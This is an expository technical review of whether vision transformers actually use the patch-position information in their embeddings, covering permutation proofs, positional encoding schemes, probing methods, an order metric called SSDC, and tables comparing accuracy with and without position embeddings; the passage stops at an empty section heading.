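# Whether vision transformers use the patch-position information their embeddings encode

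## How position enters a vision transformer, and what it means to use it

A vision transformer, or ViT, is a neural network that processes an image as a set of small square patches. It adapts the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, using image patches in place of words. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a ViT could match or beat the convolutional networks that then dominated image recognition, if trained on enough images. ViTs now serve as image encoders in segmentation systems and in models that combine vision with language.

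Self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, does not depend on where in the image a patch came from. Designers therefore supply the location separately, usually through a position embedding, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. It is easy to show that this information enters the network, but harder to tell whether the network uses it. The results seem to conflict. Scrambling a trained ViT's position embeddings can make it fail badly, yet training a ViT without them reduces its accuracy only a little. Much of the conflict arises because "use" covers several different claims.

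### From pixels to a class score

The ViT cuts a colour image of 224×224 pixels into 14 rows and 14 columns, giving 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch holds 768 numbers. The network lists these numbers in a fixed order and multiplies them by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch. The resulting vector, called a patch token, represents the patch in the rest of the network. In ViT-Base, the size that most of the experiments use, a token also has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

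The network puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens. It starts out identical for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The classifier uses only the final class token. Some ViTs omit this token and classify the average of the 196 final patch vectors, which is called average pooling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got very poor results from pooling at first because of the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, the two designs work about equally well.

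Each layer has two steps. In self-attention, every token $x_i$ yields a query, a key and a value through three learned matrices, and the network scores every pair of tokens by how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

$$q_i = x_iW_Q,\qquad k_i = x_iW_K,\qquad v_i = x_iW_V,\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. A softmax turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. ViT-Base runs twelve such "heads" in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices and with $d=64$. The layer's other step, a small two-layer network (an MLP), processes each token separately, so information passes from one patch to another only in self-attention. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector.

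### A bag of patches

Now leave out every positional signal and rearrange the patches. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $P$ be the permutation matrix that puts the rows in a new order. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, prove that

$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX)=P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X).$$

The argument goes like this:

1. A token's query, key and value depend on that token alone, so they move with it. The queries become $PXW_Q$, and likewise for keys and values.
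2. The table of scores becomes $P\,(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}P^{\top}$ (divided by $\sqrt d$ as before). It holds the same numbers as the old table, with rows and columns in the new order.
3. The softmax works along one row at a time. Each row holds the same scores as before, so each pair of patches keeps its weight, and the weight matrix $A$ becomes $PAP^{\top}$.
4. Multiplying by the reordered values gives $PAP^{\top}PXW_V$. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity, this equals $PAXW_V$, the old output in the new order.

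The other parts of a layer process each token separately, so order doesn't affect them either, and this holds for all twelve layers. A patch that shows a dog's ear ends up with the same final vector wherever it is in the list.

Suppose $P$ leaves the class token's row in place. The token's query is compared with the same keys as before, so each patch gets the same weight, and the same weighted values are added in a different order. The sum does not change (apart from rounding error), and neither does the class score. An average over the patch vectors is unchanged for the same reason. A ViT without a positional signal therefore produces the same class score for all of the more than $10^{365}$ arrangements of 196 patches. Papers often call self-attention "permutation-invariant" for this reason, but strictly, only the class output is invariant. The patch outputs are equivariant, meaning that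 they move with their patches, which matters for tasks such as segmentation, where a result is read from every patch.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this input a "bag of patches", but it preserves the layout of pixels within each patch. The matrix that turns pixels into tokens has separate weights for each of the 256 pixel locations inside a patch, so swapping two pixels within a patch changes the token. An eye, a stretch of fur or the corner of a window therefore stays intact, and only the arrangement of the 196 patches is lost. How much this loss matters depends on the patch size. With single-pixel patches, the network would have little more than a colour histogram, while with one patch covering the whole image, it would lose nothing.

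The contents of the patches also give clues to their arrangement. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained small ViTs without position embeddings and found that patches close together in the image still had more similar internal vectors than patches far apart. Neighbouring patches often contain the same sky or fur, and even an untrained network shows the pattern. The pattern vanished when Mannes shuffled the patches. This follows from the proof above, because shuffling only moves the same internal vectors to different slots, so their similarity can no longer follow the distance between slots.

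### Encodings

The original ViT uses a learned absolute embedding. The network adds to each patch token a vector $p_i$ that belongs to place $i$,

$$z_i = x_i + p_i ,$$

and does so once, before the first layer. With the class token included, the embeddings form a table of 197 rows and 768 columns, about 151,000 numbers, which the network learns along with its other weights. At the start of training the table has no trace of two dimensions. If one numbers the patches row by row from the top left, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, but nothing in the initial vectors for 1 and 15 reflects that. (Training does produce a grid pattern in them, which the next section takes up.) Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional version in which one half of $p_i$ depends on the row and the other half on the column.

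Sinusoidal embeddings enter the network by the same addition, but a formula fixes them in advance. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes them as sinusoids whose wavelength increases along the channels, the individual numbers of the vector. For a coordinate $t$, which can be a row or a column, and a vector of $D'$ channels, the version from the original language transformer is

$$p_{2m}(t)=\sin\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2m/D'}}\right),\qquad p_{2m+1}(t)=\cos\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2m/D'}}\right).$$

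For images, half of the channels commonly encode the row and the other half encode the column. The fastest channels complete a cycle in about six patches. The slow channels were designed for long texts and hardly change across a 14×14 grid. With the constant 10,000, roughly three quarters of the channels complete less than a quarter of a cycle from one edge of the image to the other.

Relative encodings leave the tokens alone and change the attention scores. In the simplest form, which Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position*, write out next to the absolute and rotary ones, the network adds a number that depends only on the offset between two patches. With $r$ for the row and $c$ for the column,

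$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+b(r_j-r_i,\;c_j-c_i).$$

On a 14×14 grid, the row and column offsets each run from −13 to 13, so a head needs at most 27×27 = 729 such numbers, which together form a relative position bias. The relative variant that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested instead learns a vector for each offset along the list of patches and takes its dot product with the query, so the bias also depends on the content of the query patch.

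Rotary encoding, or RoPE, works on queries and keys. It splits each of them into pairs of numbers, treats a pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the patch's coordinate. Write $R_\phi$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$. When two patches meet in a score, only the difference of their angles remains:

$$(R_{\phi_i}q_i)\cdot(R_{\phi_j}k_j)=q_i\cdot(R_{\phi_j-\phi_i}k_j)$$

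For one plane, with $q=(q_1,q_2)$, $k=(k_1,k_2)$ and $\Delta=\phi_j-\phi_i$, this comes to

$$(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)\cos\Delta+(q_2k_1-q_1k_2)\sin\Delta .$$

The score is the sum over all planes, divided by $\sqrt d$ as before. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) examines rotary ViT-Base networks in which each head has 32 planes, 16 that rotate with the row and 16 that rotate with the column.

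An added position embedding becomes part of the token, so later layers can copy, transform or discard it, and it passes through the values as well as the queries and keys. Rotary encoding leaves the values unchanged and affects only how much one patch attends to another, by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. These rotations supply only the offsets between patches, so if a network with rotary encoding comes to represent absolute rows and columns, it needs a fixed reference point. Mannes and colleagues find this mainly at the border of the image, where a patch has neighbours on one side only.

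### What an added embedding does to a score

Put $x_i+p_i$ in place of $x_i$ in the attention score and multiply out. Four terms appear:

$$\sqrt d\,s_{ij}=\underbrace{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}_{\text{content–content}}+\underbrace{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(p_jW_K)}_{\text{content–position}}+\underbrace{(p_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}_{\text{position–content}}+\underbrace{(p_iW_Q)\cdot(p_jW_K)}_{\text{position–position}}$$

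A bag of patches has only the content–content term, which could let one patch of fur attend to other patches of fur, wherever they lie. The content–position term could let a patch that shows a horizon attend to the top rows, whatever they contain. The position–content term could let a patch in the bottom row attend more to bright patches because of its own position. The position–position term is the same for every image and can make each patch attend to its neighbours or to its own row.

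Shi and colleagues argue that the position–position term dominates on average. If the content vectors average to zero over tokens and images, the two mixed terms average out, and the only remaining effect of position is a fixed preference for certain pairs of positions. They treat this as an approximation, and it may not hold for a single image, where the mixed terms can be large. The expansion itself also has limits. ViTs normalise each token before computing queries and keys, so the size of every term depends on the sum of content and embedding. After the first layer, a token is no longer a clean sum of the two, because attention and the MLP have mixed them.

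If training produced matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that send every $p_i$ to zero, three of the four terms would vanish and the attention weights would depend only on content, although the position embedding could still be measured in every token. If the value matrices and the MLPs also ignored the embedding, the output would not depend on position.

### Position and listing order

A computer has to list the 196 tokens in some order, but in a ViT with full attention, a token's place in that list is separate from its position in the image. Let $E_{\text{pos}}$ be the matrix of position embeddings. If each embedding moves with its patch, reordering the list gives $P(X+E_{\text{pos}})$, and by the proof above the class output stays the same. The network therefore gets position only from the embedding.

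Kutscher and colleagues tested this by training networks on patches listed in six different orders (by rows, by columns, along a diagonal, a snake, a spiral and a space-filling Hilbert curve). With every order, the ViT scored about 37.5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which is low for a ViT. Each order was the same for all images, so a given slot in the sequence always held the patch from the same place in the grid, and the network could learn the right embedding for it.

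This section's argument does not apply to architectures that give up full attention to save computation, because their results depend on the order in which the patches are listed. Transformer-XL, which processes the list in segments with a memory, lost 6.4 points when the patches were listed in a spiral and gained 1.9 when they were listed by column. Performance also changed with the order for Longformer, which restricts most attention to a window along the list, and for Mamba, which scans the list step by step.

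Patch shuffling is something else. It rearranges the patches while each grid place keeps its embedding, which gives $PX+E_{\text{pos}}$, and this generally does change the output. One can rewrite it:

$$PX+E_{\text{pos}}=P\,(X+P^{\top}E_{\text{pos}})$$

The outer $P$ only changes the order in which the tokens are listed, so it doesn't affect the class score. Shuffling the patches under fixed embeddings therefore has the same effect on the class score as leaving the patches in place and applying the inverse permutation to the embeddings. These are the same experiment on a full-attention ViT with added embeddings, although papers report them as two different ones.

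A network can also have position embeddings and still lack a positional signal. Mannes trained ViTs while randomly reshuffling the patches at every pass and keeping the embeddings in their slots, so the embedding of slot 40 gave no information about where the patch in that slot had come from. When Mannes shuffled the patches at test time, these networks showed no more spatial structure than networks without position embeddings.

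### Four questions about use

Researchers usually test whether position is decodable with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify each patch's place from a network's internal vectors. With 196 places, guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. A good result shows that the vectors contain position information, not that the network uses it. Mannes and colleagues tested a hybrid ViT-Base trained with both an added position embedding and rotary encoding. When they switched off the rotations, the accuracy of a probe in the fifth layer rose slightly, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but the model's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one, fell from 80.5% to 37.4%.

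A retraining ablation tests whether training needs the positional signal. In this experiment, one trains a second network from scratch without the signal and compares it with the original. The second network can adapt, and may draw more on texture or infer from content which patches belong together. The experiment therefore measures what the signal adds to the best solution that training finds, but it doesn't show what a network trained with the signal does with it.

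To test whether a trained network relies on the positional signal, the experimenter removes or corrupts that signal and changes nothing else (a test-time ablation). If the output changes, the network relies on the signal. The result can differ sharply from that of training without the signal. In the ablation by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, training without embeddings lowered few-shot ImageNet accuracy by less than three points. When Mannes and colleagues set the embeddings of an already trained ViT-Base to zero, its top-1 accuracy fell from 81.2% to 24.9%. The two networks were trained differently and the two scores measure different things, so the drops are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is too large for those differences to explain. The ViT-Base weights had been trained with the embeddings and had no chance to adjust to their absence. Shi and colleagues, whose own experiments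 also alter embeddings at test time, state that such tests do not capture how a model would behave after retraining.

Permuting the position embeddings of the same ViT-Base gave 28.5%, yet a probe could still identify every patch's position with 100% accuracy. Each position still had its own fixed vector, and the probe, trained after the change, learned the new assignment, while the network's weights still matched the old one. A heavy loss of this kind proves that the network relies on its position embeddings, but not that it reasons about spatial relations. The network may also fail because its training never included combinations such as a patch of sky with a bottom-row embedding.

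Whether a task can be solved without the positional signal depends on the task and its images, so no probe or test-time ablation can settle it. If a network retrained without the signal does well, a solution exists. If it does badly, training may have missed a solution. For some tasks, the permutation argument proves that no solution exists. Suppose a black image has one red patch and one blue patch, and the task is to say whether the red one is to the left or right of the blue one. Swapping the two patches changes the correct answer but leaves the bag of patches the same. A ViT without a positional signal must give both images the same answer, so it gets exactly one of each such pair right, no matter how long it trains.

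Small changes to the images can invalidate the proof. If the background brightens steadily from left to right, each patch's brightness indicates its column, and the network can solve the task from content alone by comparing the brightness around red with the brightness around blue. A particular training run might still fail to find this solution, in which case training would need the position signal even though the task does not. A network with position embeddings might well rely on them and ignore the brightness.

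## Reading patch position out of embeddings and activations

A ViT's position embeddings start out random, but during training they come to form a rough map of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this by measuring the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a large ViT with 32×32-pixel patches, which form a 7×7 grid, each position's embedding was most similar to those of nearby positions. It also resembled the others in its row and column. With larger grids, a wave pattern sometimes appeared too.

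The network received the patches as a numbered list, so it must have learned their two-dimensional layout from the images. In the same study, embeddings built from separate row and column parts did no better than embeddings based on list position alone (64.0% against 64.2% few-shot accuracy on ImageNet), which Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute to the network learning the layout itself. The exact pattern in the learned embeddings depended on the training hyperparameters. Larger images have more patches than there are learned embeddings, so when the researchers fine-tuned on them, they interpolated between embeddings on the grid, which makes sense only if neighbouring embeddings are similar.

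Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* that similarity between embeddings does not by itself give a patch's position. They looked for coordinates in the embeddings of DeiT-S, a small ViT with 384 numbers per token. UMAP, a nonlinear projection that tries to keep near neighbours together, produced a two-dimensional grid in the order of the patches. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, captured 54.6% of the variance in three dimensions. For random vectors of the same number and length, three dimensions would capture about 4%. The other 45% of the variance in the embeddings need not be noise, because a perfectly regular grid would also spread over many dimensions if the network encoded row position with waves of several lengths, as sinusoidal embeddings do.

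Ren and colleagues conclude that a patch's position can be read from its embedding, and that this explains why embeddings improve accuracy. The first conclusion follows from the projections, but the second doesn't, because a map of patch positions in the embedding table may not affect the class score.

### How the map forms

The map's origin is better evidence of use than its presence, since the embeddings change only through training. The first layer receives the sum $z_i=x_i+p_i$, so the gradient of the average loss for an embedding is the gradient for its token, averaged over the training images:

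$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image. The embeddings can therefore change during training in any network whose output depends on its patches, so change alone is weak evidence that the network uses position. Writing $p_i=\bar p+\delta_i$, where $\bar p$ is the average of all 196 embeddings, isolates position in the $\delta_i$, because a change in $\bar p$ affects all places alike. Apart from noise and regularisation, the $\delta_i$ change only where the average gradient differs from place to place, and gradient descent moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. An orderly pattern in the $\delta_i$ thus suggests that telling places apart helped lower the loss at some point in training.

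A network might use position embeddings in a modest way. Photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so an embedding that offset the typical brightness of its position could help a little. Neighbouring positions would get similar embeddings because their typical contents are similar. This would not require the network to relate one patch to another.

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, analyse an artificial dataset that rules out this explanation because every position has the same typical content. A fixed partition divides the positions into groups of equal size, such as 2×2 blocks. In each image, all the patches in one randomly chosen group contain the same feature, and its sign matches the image's label (+1 or −1). The feature also appears occasionally in other patches, with a random sign. These random occurrences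 outnumber the informative patches, and a model that only adds up weighted evidence from all positions misclassifies at least one image in eight. To do better, a model needs some knowledge of the groups.

Their simplified ViT has one layer and one attention head. A table of scores $A_{ij}$, which stands in for the products $p_i\cdot p_j$, fixes the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and a vector $v$ detects the feature. With $N$ patches, the output is

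$$F(X)=\sum_i\sigma\Big(N\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v\cdot X_j)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=x^{p}+\nu x,$$

where $p$ is an odd power of at least 3 and $\nu$ is small. Jelassi and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this model finds the groups, in three phases:

1. At first, mainly $v$ changes, and it lines up with the feature. The model now adds up every occurrence, strays included, and classifies poorly.
2. From here the loss can fall only if attention changes. The power in $\sigma$ favours agreement. With $p=3$, four patches of one sign sum to 4 and contribute 64, while three against one sum to 2 and contribute 8. Scores between patches of the same group therefore rise faster than scores between groups.
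3. With the strays damped, $v$ grows again until the model classifies nearly all images correctly.

At the end of training, each position's highest scores are exactly those for the positions in its own group. The learned groups also reduce the number of images needed to learn a new dataset with the same groups but a different feature. That number grows only polylogarithmically with the number of patches, compared with polynomially for a learner without the groups.

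The same paper gives two reasons not to read too much into the pattern. It proves that a transformer can solve the task equally well even when none of the embeddings most similar to a given one belong to its group. The task therefore does not require the pattern, which comes from the way gradient descent reaches a solution. In a second dataset, the patches were pure Gaussian noise and the label depended on a convolution over groups of patches. A one-layer ViT reached a small test error, yet its embedding similarities looked random. It must have used position, because the noise patches do not determine the label without their positions. Similarity between raw embeddings can miss such use, since attention compares $p_iW_Q$ with $p_jW_K$ and the two matrices can bring out relations that $p_i\cdot p_j$ does not show.

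Jelassi and colleagues divided the 32×32-pixel photographs in CIFAR-100 into squares and rearranged the squares in the same way in every picture. A ViT with 2-pixel patches was equally accurate for every size of square, while two convolutional networks performed poorly when the squares were small. With the smallest squares, the ViT's embedding similarities looked scattered, but undoing the rearrangement turned them back into compact neighbourhoods. The similarities evidently follow the layout of the images rather than the numbering of the patches. This fits the theory, but it would also fit the sky-and-ground explanation, because typical contents move with the squares.

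They also trained a very small ViT on ImageNet in which attention depends only on the position embeddings. It reached 68.9% accuracy, against 71.9% for the ordinary version. So a network can do fairly well using the same attention patterns for every image, though ordinary ViTs don't necessarily work that way.

### A single number for spatial order

A similarity map shows one patch at a time. To follow spatial order through the layers of many networks, Mannes introduced the spatial similarity-distance correlation, or SSDC. It applies to hidden states, the vectors $h_i$ that stand for the patches inside the network:

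$$\mathrm{SSDC}=\rho\big(\{S_{ij}\}_{i<j},\{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big),\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|},\qquad D_{ij}=|r_i-r_j|+|c_i-c_j|$$

$D_{ij}$ is the number of steps between patches $i$ and $j$ along rows and columns. Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the values. A 2×2 grid of patches has six pairs, few enough to work out by hand. The last column shows the similarities after the two right-hand patches swap vectors.

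| Pair of places | Distance | Similarity | Similarity after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left, top right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| bottom left, bottom right | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| top left, bottom left | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| top right, bottom right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| top left, bottom right | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| top right, bottom left | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Ranked from farthest to nearest, the two diagonal pairs share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, and the four adjacent pairs each get 4.5. These ranks differ from the mean rank of 3.5 by −2 and +1. The similarities in the third column have ranks 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which differ from the mean by 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The products of the paired deviations sum to 12, and dividing by $\sqrt{12\times17.5}\approx14.5$ gives an SSDC of 0.83. This is the maximum here, because the distances have ties and the similarities do not. On a 14×14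 grid the maximum is above 0.99.

After the exchange, the most similar vectors lie on the diagonals and the SSDC is −0.83. Of the 24 ways to place the four vectors, eight give 0.83, eight give 0 and eight give −0.83, so the average is zero. The average is zero for any vectors on any grid because, over all arrangements, each pair of vectors lands equally often on each pair of places. Similar vectors are therefore no nearer to each other on average than dissimilar ones.

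### Separating position from content

SSDC is high on ordinary photographs even where no position information exists, because neighbouring patches often look alike. Mannes measured an SSDC of 0.57 to 0.64 in untrained ViTs without position embeddings. In ViTs trained without position embeddings, SSDC started lower and rose sharply in the early layers.

Shuffling the patches while keeping the embedding or rotation at each position fixed removes this effect of content. Without a positional signal, the SSDC would then average zero by the argument above, so any remaining order must come from the positional signal.

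Mannes and colleagues applied this control to four ViT-Base networks with added embeddings. One, which they call "supervised", was trained to classify images from ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet. AugReg was trained to classify ImageNet images with tuned augmentation and regularisation. DINO was trained on ImageNet images without labels. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation, not the segmentation model) is a classifier whose training favours flat regions of the loss. Mannes and colleagues number the blocks (layers) from 0 and read the state that enters each block. With shuffled contents, SSDC at block 2 was 0.76 for the supervised network, 0.75 for AugReg, 0.55 for SAM and 0.47 for DINO. With the embeddings set to zero, it was 0.01 in all four.

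SSDC measures only whether similarity follows the grid. When Mannes and colleagues permuted the embeddings, SSDC fell to about 0.01, even though exact position remained decodable. SSDC also depends on resolution. In three rotary networks trained at 224×224, last-block SSDC fell by about a third on 320×320 images, though accuracy barely changed. Mannes and colleagues call SSDC a coarse proxy, best used for comparisons.

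### Exact position by depth

Mannes and colleagues trained a linear probe for each block to test how precisely a patch's hidden state identifies its position. Chance accuracy was 0.5%. They used 1,000 images per network and tested the probes on a tenth of the patches. They again shuffled the patch contents, because otherwise a probe could assign a patch of blue sky to the top row without using the position embedding.

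| Accuracy (%) entering block | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| AugReg | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO | 69.2 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 68.8 |
| SAM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 91.3 |

At block 2, the activations of every network encode nearly all the information about each patch's position. Before the last block, SAM still has almost all of this information, while the supervised network has lost most of it, although its readout accuracy of 8.1% is still sixteen times chance.

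Training as a classifier does not by itself explain the loss, because SAM is also a classifier and keeps more position information than the supervised network. The objective may still contribute, since a classifier that reads only the class token has no need for coordinates in its final patch states, and DINO, which trained without labels, keeps far more than the supervised network. SAM's top-1 accuracy is 81.0% and the supervised network's is 81.2%, so whether patch states still hold their position near the end has little to do with how well the network classifies. The networks also differ in training data and several other settings, and the comparison does not show which of these matters.

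DINO's scores rise at first, from 69.2% at block 0 to 93.7% at block 1, although the network adds no new positional signal. The first layer apparently makes position easier for a linear probe to read. The scores also depend on how one trains the probe. In another run, with a different rule for choosing the training epoch, DINO reached 99.9% at block 2.

### Rotary networks and the image border

Because rotary encoding adds nothing to the tokens, SSDC with shuffled contents is near zero at block 0. In the four rotary networks that Mannes and colleagues tested, it reached 68–100% of its peak by block 4. At that depth, probes identified the exact position of only 16–32% of patches, compared with at least 90% in the networks with added embeddings.

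Separate probes for a patch's row and column (14 classes each, chance 7.1%) were most accurate near the edges of the image. At block 4, they were right for 95–100% of patches in the edge row or column but only 14–56% in the middle, and accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge. Accuracy was still higher at the edges at block 11.

The border matters because it breaks the grid's symmetry. If the grid wrapped around, so that the right edge continued at the left, every place would have the same offsets to all the others, and with shuffled contents nothing could distinguish one column from another. In a real image, a head that attends to the patch on the left has no such patch in the first column, so the softmax must put the weight elsewhere. This could give edge patches a distinctive state. In the next layer, attention could pass information about that state to the patches beside them,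 and so on towards the middle. Nobody has traced this mechanism in these networks, but it fits the gradual decline. Mannes recalls a similar result for convolutional networks, which can learn position from the zeros that pad the image at its border.

The class token receives no rotation, so it could serve as another fixed point. Registers, which are extra tokens without a patch, could too, and DINOv3 has four of them. To test this, Mannes and colleagues stopped all patches from attending to these tokens. At block 4, edge patches remained 72–91% readable, while middle patches became even harder to read. Exact-position accuracy fell from 28.4% to 11.5% in one ViT-Base and from 31.9% to 5.5% in DINOv3, so the extra tokens do contribute.

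Rotary networks can act on offsets between patches without storing absolute coordinates, so their low scores do not mean they use position less. At block 4, DINOv3's hidden states have an SSDC of 0.95, so their similarity follows the grid closely although most patches cannot be placed exactly.

### Limits of probing

A probe is itself a trained model and may succeed through its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. Next to the real task, say naming a word's part of speech, they train a second probe on a control task in which every word has a random tag, always the same for that word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

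$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity is a sign that the representation really encodes the property, while low selectivity leaves the question open.

This check does not work for patch position. The natural control would give each of the 196 places a random label from 1 to 196. If no two places share a label, this only renames the classes, so the control probe can do exactly as well as the real one and selectivity is zero for every network. A probe for rows avoids this problem, since its control would give each place one of 14 labels at random. But 196 embeddings with 768 numbers each will normally be linearly independent, so a linear map can assign them any labels, even in an untrained network with random embeddings. An accuracy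 near 100% at block 0 therefore shows little more than that the embeddings differ from one another and that the contents of the patches do not obscure those differences.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem with words. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation contains no information about random labels. A vector that identifies a word also identifies any tag assigned to that word, just as a vector that identifies a position also identifies any label assigned to that position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this fact to control for position in a language model's reasoning. It gives every position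 in a chain of reasoning a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position, and subtracts the result. This removes the effect of position, which is what a probe of a ViT would need to measure here.

As a different control, Mannes and colleagues fitted regressions for row and column coordinates to shuffled labels and got an $R^2$ near 0. A score this low suggests that they shuffled the labels patch by patch. In that case, the control rules out faults in the test procedure but not a probe that memorises positions. SSDC is more informative here because it has no trained probe and is sensitive to the geometry of the grid.

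A low score is also ambiguous, because position may survive in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested for this in small sequence models with a probe that has one hidden layer, which recovered nothing extra where the linear probe had done badly. The depth probes in the table above are all linear, so part of the decline may reflect a change in how position is encoded. Nonlinear probes have a drawback too, since Hewitt and Liang found them less selective than linear probes at similar accuracy in part-of-speech tagging.

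None of these controls can show that the network uses the position information the probe finds. A low probe score late in the network doesn't rule out use either. The supervised ViT-Base has lost nearly all readable position information before its last block, yet its accuracy collapses without the position embeddings. An early layer might use position to let a patch with an eye gather information from the patch just below it. Once the activations encode "face", later layers can use that without the coordinates.

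## Training classifiers without position embeddings

A classifier trained without a positional signal is usually less accurate. In the retraining ablations below, accuracy is 1.6 to 9.3 points lower than in a network with added position embeddings.

### Accuracy with and without embeddings

Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer, pretrained ViT-Base with and without position embeddings, then fitted a linear classifier to its output using five labelled images per ImageNet class. Later studies made the same comparison with other training methods and models. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, used MoCo v3, which trains a network without labels to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, and also fitted a linear classifier afterwards. Chu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional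 Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers*, trained DeiT-Tiny, a ViT with under six million parameters, on labelled ImageNet images. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, did the same with ViT-Base.

Losses are larger on small datasets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Depth-Wise Convolutions in Vision Transformers for Efficient Training on Small Datasets*, trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32×32-pixel images) and Tiny-ImageNet (64×64). Mannes (2026), in the study that introduced SSDC, and Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Active Spatial Guidance*, used ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

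| Study | Model | Training | With (%) | Without (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | ViT-Base | pretraining, then five images per class | 64.2 | 61.4 | 2.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-Base | ImageNet without labels, then a linear classifier | 76.5 | 74.9 | 1.6 |
| Chu and colleagues | DeiT-Tiny | ImageNet | 72.2 | 68.2 | 4.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ViT-Base | ImageNet | 82.8 | 81.2 | 1.6 |
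| Zhang and colleagues | ViT-Small | CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 5.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ViT-Small | CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 65.7 | 8.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ViT-Small | Tiny-ImageNet | 60.9 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| Mannes | ViT-Small | ImageNet-100 | 64.1 | 56.8 | 7.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-Small | ImageNet-100 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-Base | ImageNet-100 | 66.0 | 63.6 | 2.4 |

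The "with" column shows scores with learned embeddings, except for MoCo v3, which uses sinusoidal ones. The losses were calculated from unrounded scores. In the smaller ViT-Tiny, Zhang and colleagues measured losses of 6.2, 9.3 and 5.9 points on the same three datasets.

The accuracy gap depends on which positional signal the comparison network uses. Mannes also trained a network with rotary embeddings. It reached 69.0%, which widens the gap to the network without any positional signal from 7.2 to 12.2 points. In the ViT-Small of Liu and colleagues, the gap grows from 2.7 to 4.9 points. Most of the older studies compared only against added embeddings, so they may understate how much a good positional signal can contribute.

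The losses in the CIFAR rows could come from the small number of training images, from how little each patch shows, or from both. Zhang and colleagues enlarged all images to 224×224 and cut them into 16×16 patches. CIFAR images were enlarged sevenfold, so each patch covers only about 2.3×2.3 original pixels and contains hardly any shape, compared with about 4.6×4.6 original pixels for Tiny-ImageNet. The experiment does not separate the two possible causes, so it does not establish that a ViT needs position embeddings more when it has little data.

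The two ImageNet-100 studies disagree about how much accuracy a ViT loses without position embeddings, although they use the same data and small ViTs of about the same size. Their scores are close with learned embeddings (64.1% and 65.6%) but six percentage points apart without them. Mannes trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, while Liu and colleagues trained for 130 at a much lower learning rate, and the networks differ in other details. The training recipe evidently matters more when the network gets no positional signal. Longer training or better settings may therefore recover part of a measured loss.

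### Whole patches and local features

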